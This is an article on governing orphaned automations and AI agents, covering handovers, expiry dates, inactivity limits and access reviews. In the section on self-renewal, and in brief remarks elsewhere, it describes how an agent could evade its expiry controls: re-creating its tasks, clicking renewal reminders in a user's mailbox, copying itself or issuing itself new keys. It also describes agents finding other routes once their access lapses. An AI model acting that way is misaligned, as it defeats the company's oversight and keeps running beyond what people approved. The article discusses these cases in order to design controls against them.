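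Managers who inherit their staff's agents can accumulate dozens within a few years. Suppose a manager has ten staff, 15% of staff leave or change jobs each year, and each person sponsors eight agents. The manager inherits about 12 agents a year and has 36 after three years, unless other people take some of them. When that manager leaves, all 36 pass to the next manager up, who knows even less about them. The most senior managers would end up with the agents that nobody below them wanted, and the person at the top has no manager to pass them to.

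Sponsors can't re-enable an agent once it's disabled, so a cautious manager who inherits one without knowing what it does may well leave it running.

Transferring the agents to the owner's manager works better as a temporary measure. The company could give the manager 30 days to either pass each agent to someone who uses its output or disable it. Better still, each agent could have a second sponsor in a different team, who would already know about it when the first one leaves.

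### How slowly companies remove access

Companies are slow even at the more familiar task of closing a leaver's accounts. Vanta, which sells security and compliance software, analysed its customers' task lists from January to June 2026 and reported the results in an article that Boston 25 News published. Heads of security left 49% of their tasks unfinished, and removing leavers' access made up more than 90% of that backlog. Nearly 60% of those removals had been waiting 30 days or longer.

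Together, the first two figures mean that unfinished removals were at least 44% of all the tasks these executives had. This doesn't show what share of removals run late, because Vanta doesn't report how many its customers completed. Vanta also counted only tasks that people created by hand, which leaves out removals done automatically, so the full picture is probably better than the backlog suggests. But the backlog covers only accounts that somebody knew about, and an automation that isn't on any list never becomes a task.

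Vanta also reports that when a growing company hires its first security specialist, that person closes 96% of their tasks. Small companies have fewer systems, which may account for part of this. Vanta's explanation is that in larger companies the executive accountable for a removal rarely carries it out. Handing over an automation involves the same split, since a manager has to make sure it happens but someone technical usually has to change the credential. Vanta advises naming both people when the task is created, and treating an offboarding task as an incident if it is still open after 30 days. An agent that emails customers every Monday would run at least four times in 30 days, so a week is a more sensible limit for an agent like that.

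### Handing over before someone leaves

The handover should start on the day the owner gives notice. With a month's notice, a weekly job will run about four times before the owner's last day, and each run is a chance to test the new arrangement.

1. List every automation that names the person as owner or sponsor, uses their credentials, or has a schedule in their name. As GitHub's actors show, these can be three different lists.
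2. Go through the list with the person and add whatever the records have missed.
3. Ask the people who receive the output whether they still want it. If nobody does, switch the automation off while its creator is still there to explain any side effects.
4. Find an owner and a sponsor who accept each automation that remains.
5. Give it a credential that will outlast the person, with only the access the job needs, and complete at least one run with it before the old account closes.
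6. Have the new owner make a small change alone, such as moving the next run by an hour, while the leaver can still help.
7. Put each automation's next run in the new owner's calendar and check the result. For the accountant's tax job, that could be many months after the departure.

Handing over an AI agent takes a little more work, because part of what it does depends on wording that only its creator may understand. The new owner should read the agent's instructions with the outgoing owner and ask what each vague phrase means. They should also read any notes the agent keeps between runs and delete exceptions that no longer apply. This is tedious, but it should be done before the outgoing owner moves on, because nobody else will be able to do it later.

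Someone who is dismissed without notice can't help with the handover, so the company has only its records to work from, and the account has to close at once. Microsoft's template for immediate dismissals deletes the account by default. Its standard tasks don't include transferring sponsorships, which is covered by the separate agent templates, so a company that uses the dismissal template should add that task before the deletion. Where security allows, it could also disable the account first and delete it a few weeks later, after someone has reviewed the automations that depended on it.

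Workflows also depend on accurate personnel records. *Troubleshooting*, part of a published set of controls for governing agents, has separate procedures for when the connection to the personnel system fails, when someone who sponsors many agents leaves, and when a reorganisation requires many new sponsors at once. A company that relies on workflows needs a plan for each, because when a workflow doesn't start, the result looks much the same as when nobody has left.

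### Handing over after a change of role

When someone changes jobs inside the company, their new manager has no reason to ask about the old automations. The handover therefore has to be the responsibility of the old manager, who knows the date of the move and whose team will suffer if the work goes wrong.

Microsoft's template for role changes can help, but it may send agents to the wrong person. Its task looks up the sponsor's manager. If HR updates the person's department and manager at the same time, the workflow could start after the record already names the new manager. If the renewal agent had been registered with Microsoft and sponsored by the analyst, the head of purchasing might have received an agent that sends sales quotes. Microsoft doesn't specify which manager the task uses, so this needs testing. The task would also move agents that the person should keep in the new job, such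 as one that sorts their email.

An end date for old access puts some pressure on the company to finish the handover. According to Daily.Entra.News' *Agent Default Inactivity Policy*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, workflows for role changes can now remove all of a person's access packages (bundles of access rights), by default after 15 days. If the analyst started in purchasing on a Monday, and her access to the customer database came from such a package, the agent could still read the database on that Monday and the next two, but not on the fourth Monday. The company would have three runs to move the agent off her login.

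A proper handover of the renewal agent would begin before the analyst moved. The head of renewals would agree to be its sponsor, and someone who looks after the sales software would become its owner. The owner would set up a service account that can only read contract dates and agreed prices and send email from the renewals team's shared mailbox. The analyst would explain that "the usual discount" means, say, 5% for customers of more than three years, and the owner would write that into the instructions. They would delete the note about the special price she once agreed to.

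For the first two Mondays, the agent would only draft the quotes, and her successor would read them before sending. The owner would remove the analyst's login only after that. Removing it sooner would risk the agent failing one Monday or finding some other way to produce a quote.

In the example, the analyst has already moved, which is less serious than a departure because she is still at the company. The same steps work after the move, but someone also has to compare a sample of the quotes the agent has sent since then with the contracts, because nobody was checking them at the time.

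### Automations that belong to a private person

The recruiter's agent runs on her own subscription, so after she leaves the company it will keep searching profiles every morning and will still have the descriptions of unadvertised jobs that she gave it. Her employer can't close her account or revoke a credential it never issued. It can only ask her, before she leaves, whether any of her personal accounts do work for the company or hold its information, and ask her to delete what she finds.

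Private people also fall ill, lose interest and die, and they have no personnel department to record it. GitHub's rule shows how little might happen next. A schedule depends on an active account, and an account doesn't close because its holder has died. Unless someone tells GitHub, a private project's nightly job could carry on. (GitHub's 60-day inactivity rule covers only public projects.)

For a paid service, the payment will probably fail first, when the bank closes the account or the card expires. Zittrain worried about losing this check when people pay for years in advance. The check is also crude, because a card can stay valid for several years, and relatives who find the charge on a statement may not know whether cancelling it will stop an agent that is sending strange messages or one that is paying the electricity bill.

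Someone who runs automations at home can make this easier by keeping a single page with their will or other important papers that lists what each automation does, which account it runs on and how to stop it. Automations that write to other people or spend money are better paid for monthly than yearly. Before renewing a lapsed subscription, it makes sense to look for old schedules that might start again.

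## Expiry dates and inactivity limits

A handover happens only if somebody notices it is due, and nobody did when the sales analyst moved to purchasing. A time limit takes effect even if nobody notices. Organisations use two kinds, expiry dates and inactivity limits, which catch different automations.

An automation with an expiry date stops on that day unless someone renews it, however often it runs. An inactivity limit disables an automation that hasn't run for a set time. The renewal agent runs every Monday, so an inactivity limit of 30 or 60 days would never disable it. A 90-day expiry date would have stopped it no more than 90 days after the analyst last renewed it.

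The accountant's April tax job has the opposite problem. A 60-day inactivity limit would disable it every June, even though the accountant will need it again the next spring. An expiry date at the end of each May would suit it better, because the reminder would arrive while the accountant still remembers whether the job was useful.

Inactivity limits are still worth having because they take almost no staff time and clear away abandoned trials. In Arrakis's sample, a 60-day limit would have stopped about three-quarters of the agents. But any run restarts the inactivity count, including one that an outsider starts through an open webhook, so the limit gives no protection once an intruder is using the agent.

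### Leases

Expiry dates for software resemble an older idea in computing, the lease. In 1989 Cary Gray and David Cheriton described leases for a file server that lets many computers keep their own copies of a file. Before anyone changes the file, the server needs approval from every computer that holds a copy, so it could wait forever if one of them has crashed. Gray and Cheriton proposed granting each computer its rights for a limited term, so that the server would have to wait only until the term ran out. Shorter terms reduced the wait but required more renewal messages.

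Companies face the same trade-off with automations, except that a person has to do the renewing. A computer can renew its own lease because the renewal only has to show that the computer is still working. An orphaned automation usually still works, so its renewal has to show that someone still wants it.

### Inactivity limits in practice

In March 2026 a customer asked how to notify an agent's owner when nobody had used the agent for 30 days. Microsoft (2026) replied that Agent 365 didn't support this yet, but described rules administrators could use to detect idle agents and then warn the owner or disable the agent.

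Microsoft has since released a preview of a ready-made policy for its agent identities. According to Entra Diff, the policy notifies owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the identity after 90 days and deletes it after 455. Administrators can switch the policy on, decide which agents it covers and name fallback recipients for the notices, since some agents have no owner.

The 455 days are 90 plus 365, so an agent can be restored for a year after Microsoft disables it. Suppose the tax job were an agent with one of these identities, and it last ran on 10 April 2026. Microsoft would send the notice on 9 June and disable the agent on 9 July. The accountant would find it disabled the following April, about three months before Microsoft would permanently delete it on 9 July 2027. If the accountant is only the sponsor, an owner or administrator would have to re-enable it during the busiest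 weeks of the tax year. That is annoying, but deletion after 120 or 180 days would be much worse.

The US Department of Defense is stricter with accounts. STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Entra ID must automatically disable accounts after a 35-day period* (2025) reproduces its security baseline for Microsoft's identity system, which requires accounts to be disabled after 35 days of inactivity because an attacker could use an inactive account for a long time without its owner noticing. The baseline exempts emergency accounts and "infrequently used" accounts, but it defines the latter narrowly as local administrator accounts for times when the network or normal login is down. An ordinary account that runs one job a year would not be exempt.

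The baseline also includes a sample script that administrators might well copy. It fetches every user and disables those whose last sign-in was more than 35 days ago. It does not exclude the emergency accounts that the rule exempts. It also relies on the last interactive sign-in, meaning one by a person, which Microsoft records separately from sign-ins by software. An account that only a nightly job uses could therefore look idle even if the job signed in a few hours earlier.

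GitHub disables the scheduled jobs in a public repository (a project's store of code) after 60 days without activity in the repository, according to its *Disabling and enabling a workflow*. The jobs' own runs don't count as activity. GitHub will therefore disable a useful job that ran successfully the night before if the code is finished and nobody needs to change it. The rule also lets a pointless nightly job run for years if developers change the code in the same repository every week.

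GitHub also disables scheduled jobs by default when someone makes their own copy of a public repository, which is sensible because few people who copy a project mean to run its nightly jobs. In both cases the job's file stays in place and a user can switch the job back on. But the 60-day rule doesn't apply to private repositories, where companies keep most of their internal jobs.

### Expiry dates in agent tools

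Some newer tools for AI agents have true expiry dates. A developer might ask Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to check every ten minutes whether a new version of a website has gone live. According to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, a recurring task like this expires seven days after it is created, however often it runs. It runs one last time and then deletes itself. Anthropic says this "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". Among other agent tools, Qoder deletes recurring tasks after seven days, and WorkBuddy's *Scheduled Tasks* gives a limit of three days, also with a final run.

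These are some of the least worrying automations in a company, because they run only while the program is open on somebody's computer or in a background session. Anthropic also offers cloud tasks, which run on its servers even when the user's laptop is closed and take actions in the user's name. One-off cloud tasks turn themselves off after they run, but Anthropic mentions no expiry date for recurring ones, which are the easiest to forget.

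Cloud tasks stop when they lose something they depend on. If a task's connection to GitHub is missing, the task skips its runs for up to 72 hours and then turns off. If the user's subscription pauses, Anthropic puts the tasks on hold, and the user has to turn them back on afterwards. This hold resembles the payment check Zittrain described and has the same weakness when an employer pays.

Snowflake's *Scheduled tasks* describes how users of the data company's coding agent can set an end date or a maximum number of runs for a task. A maximum number of runs suits something like a survey reminder that should go out four times. But by default, tasks never end, and people who set an end date are probably the least likely to forget the task.

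| Where the rule applies | What the clock measures | Limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft agent identities (preview) | Time since the agent was last active | 60, 90 and 455 days | Notice, then disabling, then deletion |
| US defence baseline for Microsoft accounts | Time since the last sign-in | 35 days | Disabling |
| GitHub schedules in public repositories | Time since the last activity in the repository | 60 days | Disabling |
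| Claude Code, recurring tasks in a session | Time since creation | 7 days | One last run, then deletion |
| Qoder | Time since creation | 7 days | Deletion |
| WorkBuddy | Time since creation | 3 days | One last run, then deletion |
| Anthropic cloud tasks | Time without a GitHub connection | 72 hours | Task turns off |
| Snowflake agent tasks | Date or number of runs, if the user sets one | None by default | Task ends |

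None of these limits would have stopped the renewal agent, because most belong to other products and Microsoft's applies only to idle agents. A company that wants expiry dates on everything has to add most of them itself, for example with a script that switches off anything past its expiry date in the inventory.

According to Entra Diff, Microsoft is also trying out broader policies for agent identities that require somebody to reconfirm each agent periodically. These policies include grace periods and actions for agents that nobody reconfirms, so they amount to an expiry date.

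### How long a term should be

Suppose a company has 1,000 automations, only the person responsible for each one can renew it, and a renewal takes three minutes. If people are equally likely to leave at any point in a term of T days, an orphan runs for T / 2 days on average before it stops. The company also needs 1,000 × 365 / T renewals a year. Suppose too that people miss 2% of the renewals they should have made. (The 2% is a guess, and a company should replace it with its own figure after the first few months.)

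| Term | Average time an orphan keeps running | Renewals a year | Staff time a year | Needed automations wrongly stopped each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 12,167 | 608 hours | 243 |
| 90 days | 45 days | 4,056 | 203 hours | 81 |
| 365 days | about 183 days | 1,000 | 50 hours | 20 |

Halving the time that orphans run doubles both the work and the number of needed automations stopped by mistake. With a 30-day limit, the company would wrongly stop nearly one every working day. Staff would soon start renewing everything without reading it, or find ways around the system.

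The calculation overstates the benefit of expiry dates because it assumes that nobody renews an orphaned automation. The analyst, now in the purchasing department, could still renew the agent, perhaps thinking that she was doing her old team a favour. Renewal is useful only if the person renewing also has to say who uses the automation now.

A single term for everything wastes effort on harmless jobs. The company could instead put the 100 automations that write to outsiders, move money or have wide access on a 30-day term, 300 medium-risk ones on 90 days, and the other 600 on a year. Renewals would take about 61, 61 and 30 hours a year for the three groups, or 152 in total, and the company would wrongly stop about 61 automations a year. That is a quarter less work than a 90-day term for everything, and the most dangerous orphans would run for 15 days on average instead of 45. However, a harmless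 orphan could run for up to a year.

It is possible to be more exact about how far the term should shrink as the risk grows. Let r be the cost of one renewal, including the risk of missing it, q the chance that an automation becomes orphaned in a given year, and h the harm that an orphan does per day. The yearly cost of one automation is then roughly:

cost = q × h × T / 2 + r × 365 / T

The first part grows with the term and the second shrinks. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

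best term = √(730 × r / (q × h))

If a renewal costs $5, 10% of automations become orphaned each year and an orphan does $1 of harm a day, the best term is about 191 days. For an automation that could do 16 times as much harm, it is about 48 days, or a quarter as long. Few managers could estimate the daily harm in dollars, but many could say that one agent is about ten times as risky as another. The riskier one should then have a term about a third as long.

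This rule works badly when a wrongful stop is very expensive. The $5 renewal cost might consist of $3 of staff time and a 2% chance of a wrongful stop that costs $100. If the stop would cost $5,000, as it might if a hospital department depends on the output, a renewal costs $103. The best term for the riskier automation then rises from 48 days to about 217, even though that automation most needs watching.

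A better solution is to miss fewer renewals. If two people get the reminder and each independently misses 2% of them, both will miss only 0.04%. The expected cost of a wrongful stop falls from $100 to $2 per renewal, and the best term returns to about 48 days. The bystander effect would make the real improvement smaller, but good warnings still make short terms more affordable as well as preventing wrongful stops.

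### When the expiry date does the damage

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, lost its private cloud at Google in May 2024. Google later explained that its staff had left one setting blank when they created the private cloud, and its system had treated the blank as a one-year term. When the year ended, the system deleted the private cloud. UniSuper got no warning because Google sent warnings only for deletions that customers had requested. Members couldn't see their accounts for about a week. Backups stored outside the private cloud helped UniSuper recover.

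Expired certificates cause a similar failure. A certificate is a file that proves the identity of a website or program, and each has an end date. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson software cut off mobile data for customers of O2, a British phone network, for most of a day. The software worked normally until the date passed, so users had no warning.

Nobody at UniSuper knew that its environment had an end date, so the inventory should show every automation's expiry date, and a person should choose that date. If someone leaves the field blank, the safest default is a short term, after which the system disables the automation and sends a message. A blank field led to deletion in Google's tool, while Snowflake tasks run forever by default.

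The first warning has to come early enough for someone on holiday to return and see it before the automation is disabled. Microsoft's inactivity policy gives 30 days' notice, which covers most holidays but not parental leave or a long illness. Warnings should also go to the people who receive the output, since they will notice if it stops. An internal report could carry a line at the bottom such as "This report will end on 1 March unless Finance renews it." Quotes to customers shouldn't carry such a line, so the warning for the renewal agent would go to the renewals team's shared mailbox.

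A grace period after the expiry date gives people a second chance to respond. Low-risk jobs can keep running for two more weeks while reminders go to more senior people. During its grace period, the renewal agent could write drafts but not send them, so customers wouldn't receive wrong quotes and the team would notice that nothing had gone out on Monday.

After the grace period, the company should disable the automation but keep its instructions and settings, so that restoring it takes minutes. Microsoft's extra 365 days before deletion are a good model, because a job that runs once a year will come due in that time and somebody will notice it didn't run. Claude Code's session tasks delete themselves straight away, but they are usually a sentence or two that the developer can retype.

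Disabling an automation should stop its trigger as well as remove its access. Microsoft recommends time-limited bundles of access rights for agents, so the rights expire even if nobody remembers to remove them. But an agent scheduled to produce a quote every Monday will still start after its access expires, get an error, and may look for another way to produce the quote. Ending its schedule on the same day as its access prevents this.

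A company introducing expiry dates also needs to stagger them. If all 1,000 automations start a 90-day term on the same day, they will all expire together, and 50 hours of renewals will fall in one week. With staggered dates, there would be about 11 renewals a day. If the system is about to stop more than, say, 20 automations in one day, an administrator should check first, because a broken email server may have kept the reminders from arriving.

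### Stopping after repeated failures

An automation that runs and fails every night still counts as active under an inactivity limit, and its expiry date could be months away. The Linux servers that kept requesting antivirus updates from an abandoned bucket were in this state. A rule that stops a job after several consecutive failures, and notifies someone of the reason, would have caught them.

Saving money is a weak reason for such a rule. *Resource Usage and Optimization Opportunities in Workflows of GitHub Actions* (2024) examined 1.3 million runs and found that an average repository on a paid plan cost $504 a year. Building and testing software used 91.2% of the resources, and schedules triggered 15.5% of that work. Scheduled building and testing therefore cost such a repository about $70 a year, and cancelling only the runs that keep failing would save less.

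The better reason is that a long series of failures suggests that nobody is responsible for the job. If a nightly job has failed 30 times and no one has repaired it or switched it off, either nobody gets the error messages or nobody cares about the result. Failures are also easier for a computer to count than most other signs of an orphaned job.

The limit shouldn't be too low, because jobs also fail for temporary reasons. Suppose each of 1,000 nightly jobs has a 5% chance of failing on any night, independently of the night before. A rule that stops a job after three failures in a row would wrongly stop about 43 jobs a year, while a limit of five would wrongly stop about one every nine years. But real failures tend to cluster. If a supplier's service is down from Friday to Tuesday, hundreds of healthy jobs could each fail five times. Requiring five failures spread over at least a week is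 safer, and the brake on mass stops would also help. For a weekly job, two or three failures are enough, since five would take more than a month.

Counting failures works less well for AI agents. Anthropic marks a cloud task's run as successful if the session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure, even if Claude couldn't do the work. Blocked network requests and missing tools appear only in the run's transcript. An agent could therefore fail at its task every night for a year while every run is marked successful. For agents, the count has to use a result that someone can check outside the run, such as whether a quote went out and matched the contract.

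Whatever stops an automation should also record the reason. According to Anthropic, its developer platform has a field for this on each scheduled agent and also records whether the agent is active. Without a recorded reason, an administrator who finds a stopped job can't tell whether its term ran out, it kept failing or a colleague switched it off after an incident, and might switch it back on when it should stay off.

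### Why an agent must not renew itself

A renewal by a person shows that someone still knows about the automation and wants it. If the automation can renew itself, a renewal shows only that the software is running, which the company could have learned from the logs.

Even simple scripts can get around an inactivity limit. When code has not changed for 50 days, *Keepalive Workflow*, an add-on for GitHub's scheduled jobs, makes an empty change or uses GitHub's programming interface so that the schedule avoids the 60-day limit and continues indefinitely. Its users' complaint is understandable, since GitHub would otherwise disable useful jobs in finished projects, but the job will also keep running after its creator loses interest in it. Another add-on only sends warnings as the 60 days run out, which leaves the decision to a person.

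An agent may be able to renew its own scheduled tasks without an add-on. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, the model itself uses the tools that create, list and cancel scheduled tasks. It advises users who need a task for more than seven days to cancel it and create it again before it expires. If a developer tells the agent to keep watching something until it is finished, the agent could reasonably follow that advice itself every week. Renewing the task would be a step towards the goal it was given, so the agent wouldn't have to be malicious or even unusual to do it.

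An agent could also get around its expiry date indirectly. The renewal agent uses the analyst's login, so if its tools can open her mailbox, it could find the reminder and click the link. An agent that can create other agents could make a copy with a new expiry date, and one that can issue keys could give itself a new key before the old one expires. These are easier to prevent than to spot later in a log, where the renewal would appear under the analyst's name.

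The strongest protection is to keep renewals in a system that the automation's credentials can't open, and to ask the person renewing to sign in again with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. Anything an automation creates should expire no later than the automation itself. The right to renew should belong to sponsors, because an owner can be a software account. *Control 2.26*, part of an unofficial set of controls for Microsoft's agents, similarly requires a person to actively approve each renewal, and it sets a maximum term for an agent's access according to the level of risk.

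Saved instructions shouldn't count as approval either. Anthropic applies this principle to cloud tasks. When a schedule starts a run, Claude receives the saved prompt as its assignment, but the prompt can't serve as consent for actions during the run because no user is present. By the same principle, if the analyst had written "renew yourself whenever necessary" into the agent's instructions, that wouldn't count as a renewal.

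A company can require a person to extend an automation's expiry date and still let software renew its credentials automatically, which is the usual remedy for expired certificates, if it keeps the two dates separate. The agent's credential might last an hour, with software replacing it as often as necessary until the automation's own expiry date, then stopping unless a person has extended that date. A forgotten credential then can't cause an outage before the automation expires, and a stolen one is useful for an hour at most.

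## Regular review by the owner

An expiry date forces someone to decide whether an automation continues, but that person can renew it without looking at it. Recertification is a recurring review in which a responsible person examines what the automation does and can access, then confirms, changes or ends it. Companies have long run similar "access reviews", in which managers check which employees may use which system, largely because financial and health regulations require them. Most of the evidence on how well people review comes from these access reviews.

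### How a review runs

The request should go to the sponsor, who judges whether the automation is still worth having, while the owner supplies the technical facts. Kern (2026), in a dissertation on managing access rights, explains that a central IT team can't do this alone because it usually understands the overall structure but not the details. A department head knows what the staff have to do, and a system administrator knows what a permission allows. For the hospital's nightly copy, only the department that reads the reports can say whether they still matter.

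*Control 2.26*, the unofficial controls for Microsoft's agents, bases reviews on risk. The sponsor and a compliance officer review company-wide agents every quarter, the sponsor alone reviews a team's agents once a year, and purely personal agents need no review. The renewal agent began as one analyst's own project, so it could easily be classed as personal and go unreviewed unless somebody noticed that it reads the customer database.

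Reviewers should see the inventory entry in plain language, the changes since the last review and a recent sample of the output. They should be able to keep the automation, keep it with changes such as narrower access, transfer it to a more suitable owner, end it, or answer "I don't know". Kern notes that reviewers tend to accept existing access when in doubt, so if the only options are "approve" and "deny", many reviewers who are unsure will approve.

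When a review is inconclusive, there should be a deadline for a decision. Under GitLab's *Access Review Procedure*, if a review can't establish that someone's access is appropriate, their manager has seven days to settle the matter. If the manager and the reviewer don't agree by then, GitLab removes the access. If the risk is too high to wait, GitLab removes the access immediately and the person has to apply again.

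The company also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. Under *Control 2.26*, the agent loses its access. The same happens in Microsoft's system when an agent has a bundle of access rights with an end date. The sponsor gets a warning and can ask for an extension, which may need another round of approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the access ends on that date.

Reviewers will be more willing to shut down an automation if they can undo a mistake. While a review is open, Okta's *Security access reviews* lets reviewers restore access they have removed. A company could do the same for automations by keeping each review open for at least two scheduled runs. If shutting down the renewal agent was wrong, the renewals team will probably notice by the second Monday, while the reviewer can still reverse the decision.

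Microsoft has only recently begun to automate reviews of the agents themselves. In May 2026, when these reviews were still manual, a customer asked how to set one up, and Microsoft replied that administrators controlled such actions for now. Microsoft has since begun to preview periodic reconfirmation, which also sends notifications, according to Entra Diff. Anyone relying on it should create a test agent, ignore the reminders and note what happens and when. Reconfirmation wouldn't cover the renewal agent, which has no Microsoft identity of its own.

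### How well people review

Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, asked ten specialists what share of access rights in medium and large organisations is unnecessary. The average answer was about 23%. In a real case the researchers cite from earlier work, reviewers removed 1.2% of access rights. If both numbers held for the same organisation, its reviewers would have removed about one in twenty of the unnecessary rights.

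The two numbers come from different sources, and the 23% is a guess by practitioners. An organisation that reviews its rights every year may also have fewer left to remove. Even so, the gap is too wide for these differences to explain all of it.

Baumer and colleagues then ran an experiment with 102 students, mostly of business informatics and IT security. Each played the head of a marketing department and reviewed 160 access rights, half of which were needed. A one-page description of the department's teams contained enough information to get every decision right. For a third of the students, the software had already ticked "accept" for everything, for another third it had ticked "reject", and for the rest it had ticked nothing.

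| Ticked beforehand | Average time | Unneeded rights removed, out of 80 | Needed rights removed by mistake, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 minutes | 60 | 8 |
| "Accept" | 19 minutes | 59 | 7 |
| "Reject" | 21 minutes | 64 | 13 |

The last two columns are worked out from the paper's averages. The ticks changed how many rights people removed and how much time they spent, but the differences in quality between the groups were not statistically significant. (Baumer and colleagues describe the "reject" group as removing fewer unneeded rights than the group with no ticks. They measured the share of unneeded rights among those each person kept, and a few extreme reviewers can distort an average of such shares.)

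Across all three groups, students kept about 19 of the 80 rights they should have removed, even though they had the answers in front of them, no colleague to offend and no other work waiting. Managers with poorer information will probably do worse, and they also have a reason to approve rights. As the researchers point out, people quickly notice a right removed by mistake and blame whoever removed it. Nobody notices one kept by mistake, and everyone who approved it in earlier reviews shares any blame.

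The students spent about eight seconds on each decision. Those who took longer didn't generally do better, but the six who finished in six minutes or less, at about two seconds a decision, made the access rights less accurate on average. They scored 77% on the researchers' accuracy measure, down from 87% before the review. One student accepted everything and another rejected everything, each following the ticks already on the screen.

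Better advice on the screen has a limited effect. Baumer and colleagues regrouped the answers to simulate reviews in which every tick was correct or every tick was wrong. The students kept about 16 of the 80 unneeded rights with correct ticks and about 21 with wrong ones. *To authorize or not authorize* (2014) reports similarly limited gains in accuracy from a new review screen, which it compared with two commercial products in a test with 340 people. The new screen made people more efficient in five of seven tasks, but more accurate in only one and less accurate in another.

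The students who rated their own performance higher tended to have higher measured accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.6. A company that never learns the right answers can still ask reviewers how confident they are and give the least confident reviewers' lists to someone else.

Two of the researchers work for Nexis, which sells the review software used in the experiment. Their main result doesn't favor the software, though, since the feature they tested didn't significantly improve review quality.

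### What the errors add up to

Suppose a company has 1,000 automations, of which 100 should be stopped. Its reviewers catch 60% of those and wrongly stop 2% of the other 900. The review therefore stops 60 automations correctly, leaves 40 running that should have been stopped, and stops 18 that people need. Almost a quarter of the 78 stopped automations were stopped by mistake.

A second round catches 60% of the 40 missed in the first and leaves 16, if the errors in the two rounds are independent. If the same people look at the same screen and repeat their mistakes, all 40 remain after every round. Most companies are probably somewhere in between. If half of the 40 misses are due to chance and the other half to reviewers lacking information, 28 remain after the second round and about 23 after the third. Each extra round also stops about 18 more automations that are still needed.

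Suppose another 50 automations a year should be shut down, and the company reviews all its automations annually. If review errors are independent from year to year, the number still running by mistake after each review settles at about 33. If reviewers repeat the same errors, that number grows by 20 a year, from 40 to 140 after five years.

The 60% and 2% are assumptions, and the research suggests that both could be far off. The table applies other rates to the same 1,000 automations.

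| Reviewers who perform like | Rightly ended | Still running, should end | Needed but stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 60 | 40 | 18 |
| The students, all groups together | 76 | 24 | 104 |
| The real case that removed 1.2% of rights | 12 at most | 88 at least | 12 at most |

The students' results look alarming because needed automations outnumber unneeded ones nine to one, so even a modest error rate leads to many wrong rejections. The students may have rejected more freely because half of the automations on their list were unneeded. Managers who know that most of the automations they review are needed will wrongly reject fewer of them but miss more of the unneeded ones, as seems to have happened in the real case.

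A company can measure how often its reviewers catch unwanted automations by adding to each list a few that it has already switched off and knows nobody wants. If reviewers approve 6 out of 15, they are catching about 60%, although with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 85%. Telling reviewers beforehand that the lists contain such items is fairer and might also make them read more carefully.

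Making the errors in successive reviews independent takes some planning. The sponsor could review an automation one year and a person who receives its output the next. Because they have different information, they are less likely to miss the same things.

### Questions that need a look

Requiring a comment doesn't guarantee that the reviewer has looked. Baumer and colleagues interviewed a specialist who had required a note for each access right under review, and one user filled every note with question marks to get past the check. Some software makes approval even easier. Microsoft's *Review access to groups and applications in access reviews* describes a button that accepts the system's recommendations for everyone the reviewer hasn't yet considered.

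The system bases these recommendations on whether a person has signed in within 30 days, or on whether colleagues have the same access. For automations, the sign-in test would produce the same errors as an inactivity limit. The comparison with colleagues would be more useful for the renewal agent, because few people in purchasing need the customer database.

It is better to ask the reviewer for facts they can get only by opening something or talking to someone. Each of the six questions below is followed by what it would reveal if the renewal agent came up for review after the analyst's move.

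| Question | Where the reviewer has to look | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| How many customers did it write to on its last run? | The sent emails | Whether the agent is still sending quotes, and to how many people |
| Does the price in this quote match the contract? | One quote and the customer's contract | A missing discount, if an administrator has renamed the price column |
| Who last used the result, and for what? | The renewals team | The analyst's successor relies on the quotes but has never heard of the agent |
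| Whose name is on the emails, and what is that person's job now? | An email and the staff directory | The sender works in purchasing |
| What can it open that it hasn't needed since the last review? | The permissions and the access log | Supplier contracts, if the analyst gained access to them when she moved |
| What would the team do next Monday if it didn't run? | The renewals team | Nobody writes quotes by hand any more, so they need a plan before anyone ends it |

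A computer can check the first answer against its own records and return the form if the number is wrong. It should also choose the quote for the second question at random, because a reviewer in a hurry will pick one that looks right. Answers to the third and sixth questions are the hardest to fake because they require a conversation. A reviewer could have an AI assistant answer most of the others, perhaps correctly, but then nobody responsible would have seen what the agent does.

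If these questions take ten minutes per automation, asking them every quarter about the 100 riskiest automations takes about 67 hours a year. For the other 900, asking once a year who last used the result might take three minutes each, or 45 hours in total. Baumer and colleagues found that longer reviews were associated with more frustration, and they suggest splitting reviews into smaller parts and limiting some to rights that are new or have changed. Asking an owner to review ten automations a month is more realistic than asking for 120 every December.

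Software can also help by pointing reviewers to the most unusual cases. Kern describes a test at a large pharmaceutical technology company with 35,559 digital identities. The researchers used records of past job changes to learn rules about which access rights people normally gain or lose when they move. Twenty strong rules flagged 1,157 cases where someone appeared to hold a role they shouldn't have. Company experts checked a selection and confirmed that it included likely excess access, but they didn't have time to investigate every case. Such a rule might well have flagged the analyst, who kept her access to the customer database after leaving sales.

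### What should prompt an early review

Some changes immediately make the last review out of date, and an AI agent can undergo several such changes between scheduled reviews.

| Event | What the earlier approval didn't cover | How to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| New model | A different reading of the same instructions | The model's name in each run's record |
| New tool | Actions the sponsor never considered | Comparison with the tool list at the last review |
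| Wider access | More data, or more people it can write to | Changes to the credential or to its holder's rights |
| Changed instruction | A different task | Comparison with a saved copy of the text |
| Rise in cost or number of actions | A larger effect on customers or the budget | Bills and counts for each agent |
| New sponsor | Everything, as far as the new person is concerned | Changes to the inventory |

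Microsoft argues for reviewing an agent's access when its sponsor changes. It notes that a new sponsor who is notified can immediately check whether that access is still justified and remove what the agent no longer needs.

New tools may be the hardest change to notice, because an agent that finds tools as it works may gain new powers without anyone editing it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) observe that modern agents increasingly discover and combine tools this way, and they cite a count of 177,436 tools created for a single widely used standard between November 2024 and February 2026. The company should therefore fix the list of permitted tools at each review and block any other tool until the sponsor has approved it.

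Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should decide whether an action is allowed each time an agent calls a tool, rather than rely on a broad credential issued at the start. By the same reasoning, a sponsor's approval of one set of tools is weak evidence that they would approve the next. Checks on each action and periodic reviews catch different problems. The renewal agent runs about 13 times between quarterly reviews, and a check on each action could stop it from writing to someone who isn't a customer during those runs. But only a person could discover that the renewals team no longer wants the quotes.

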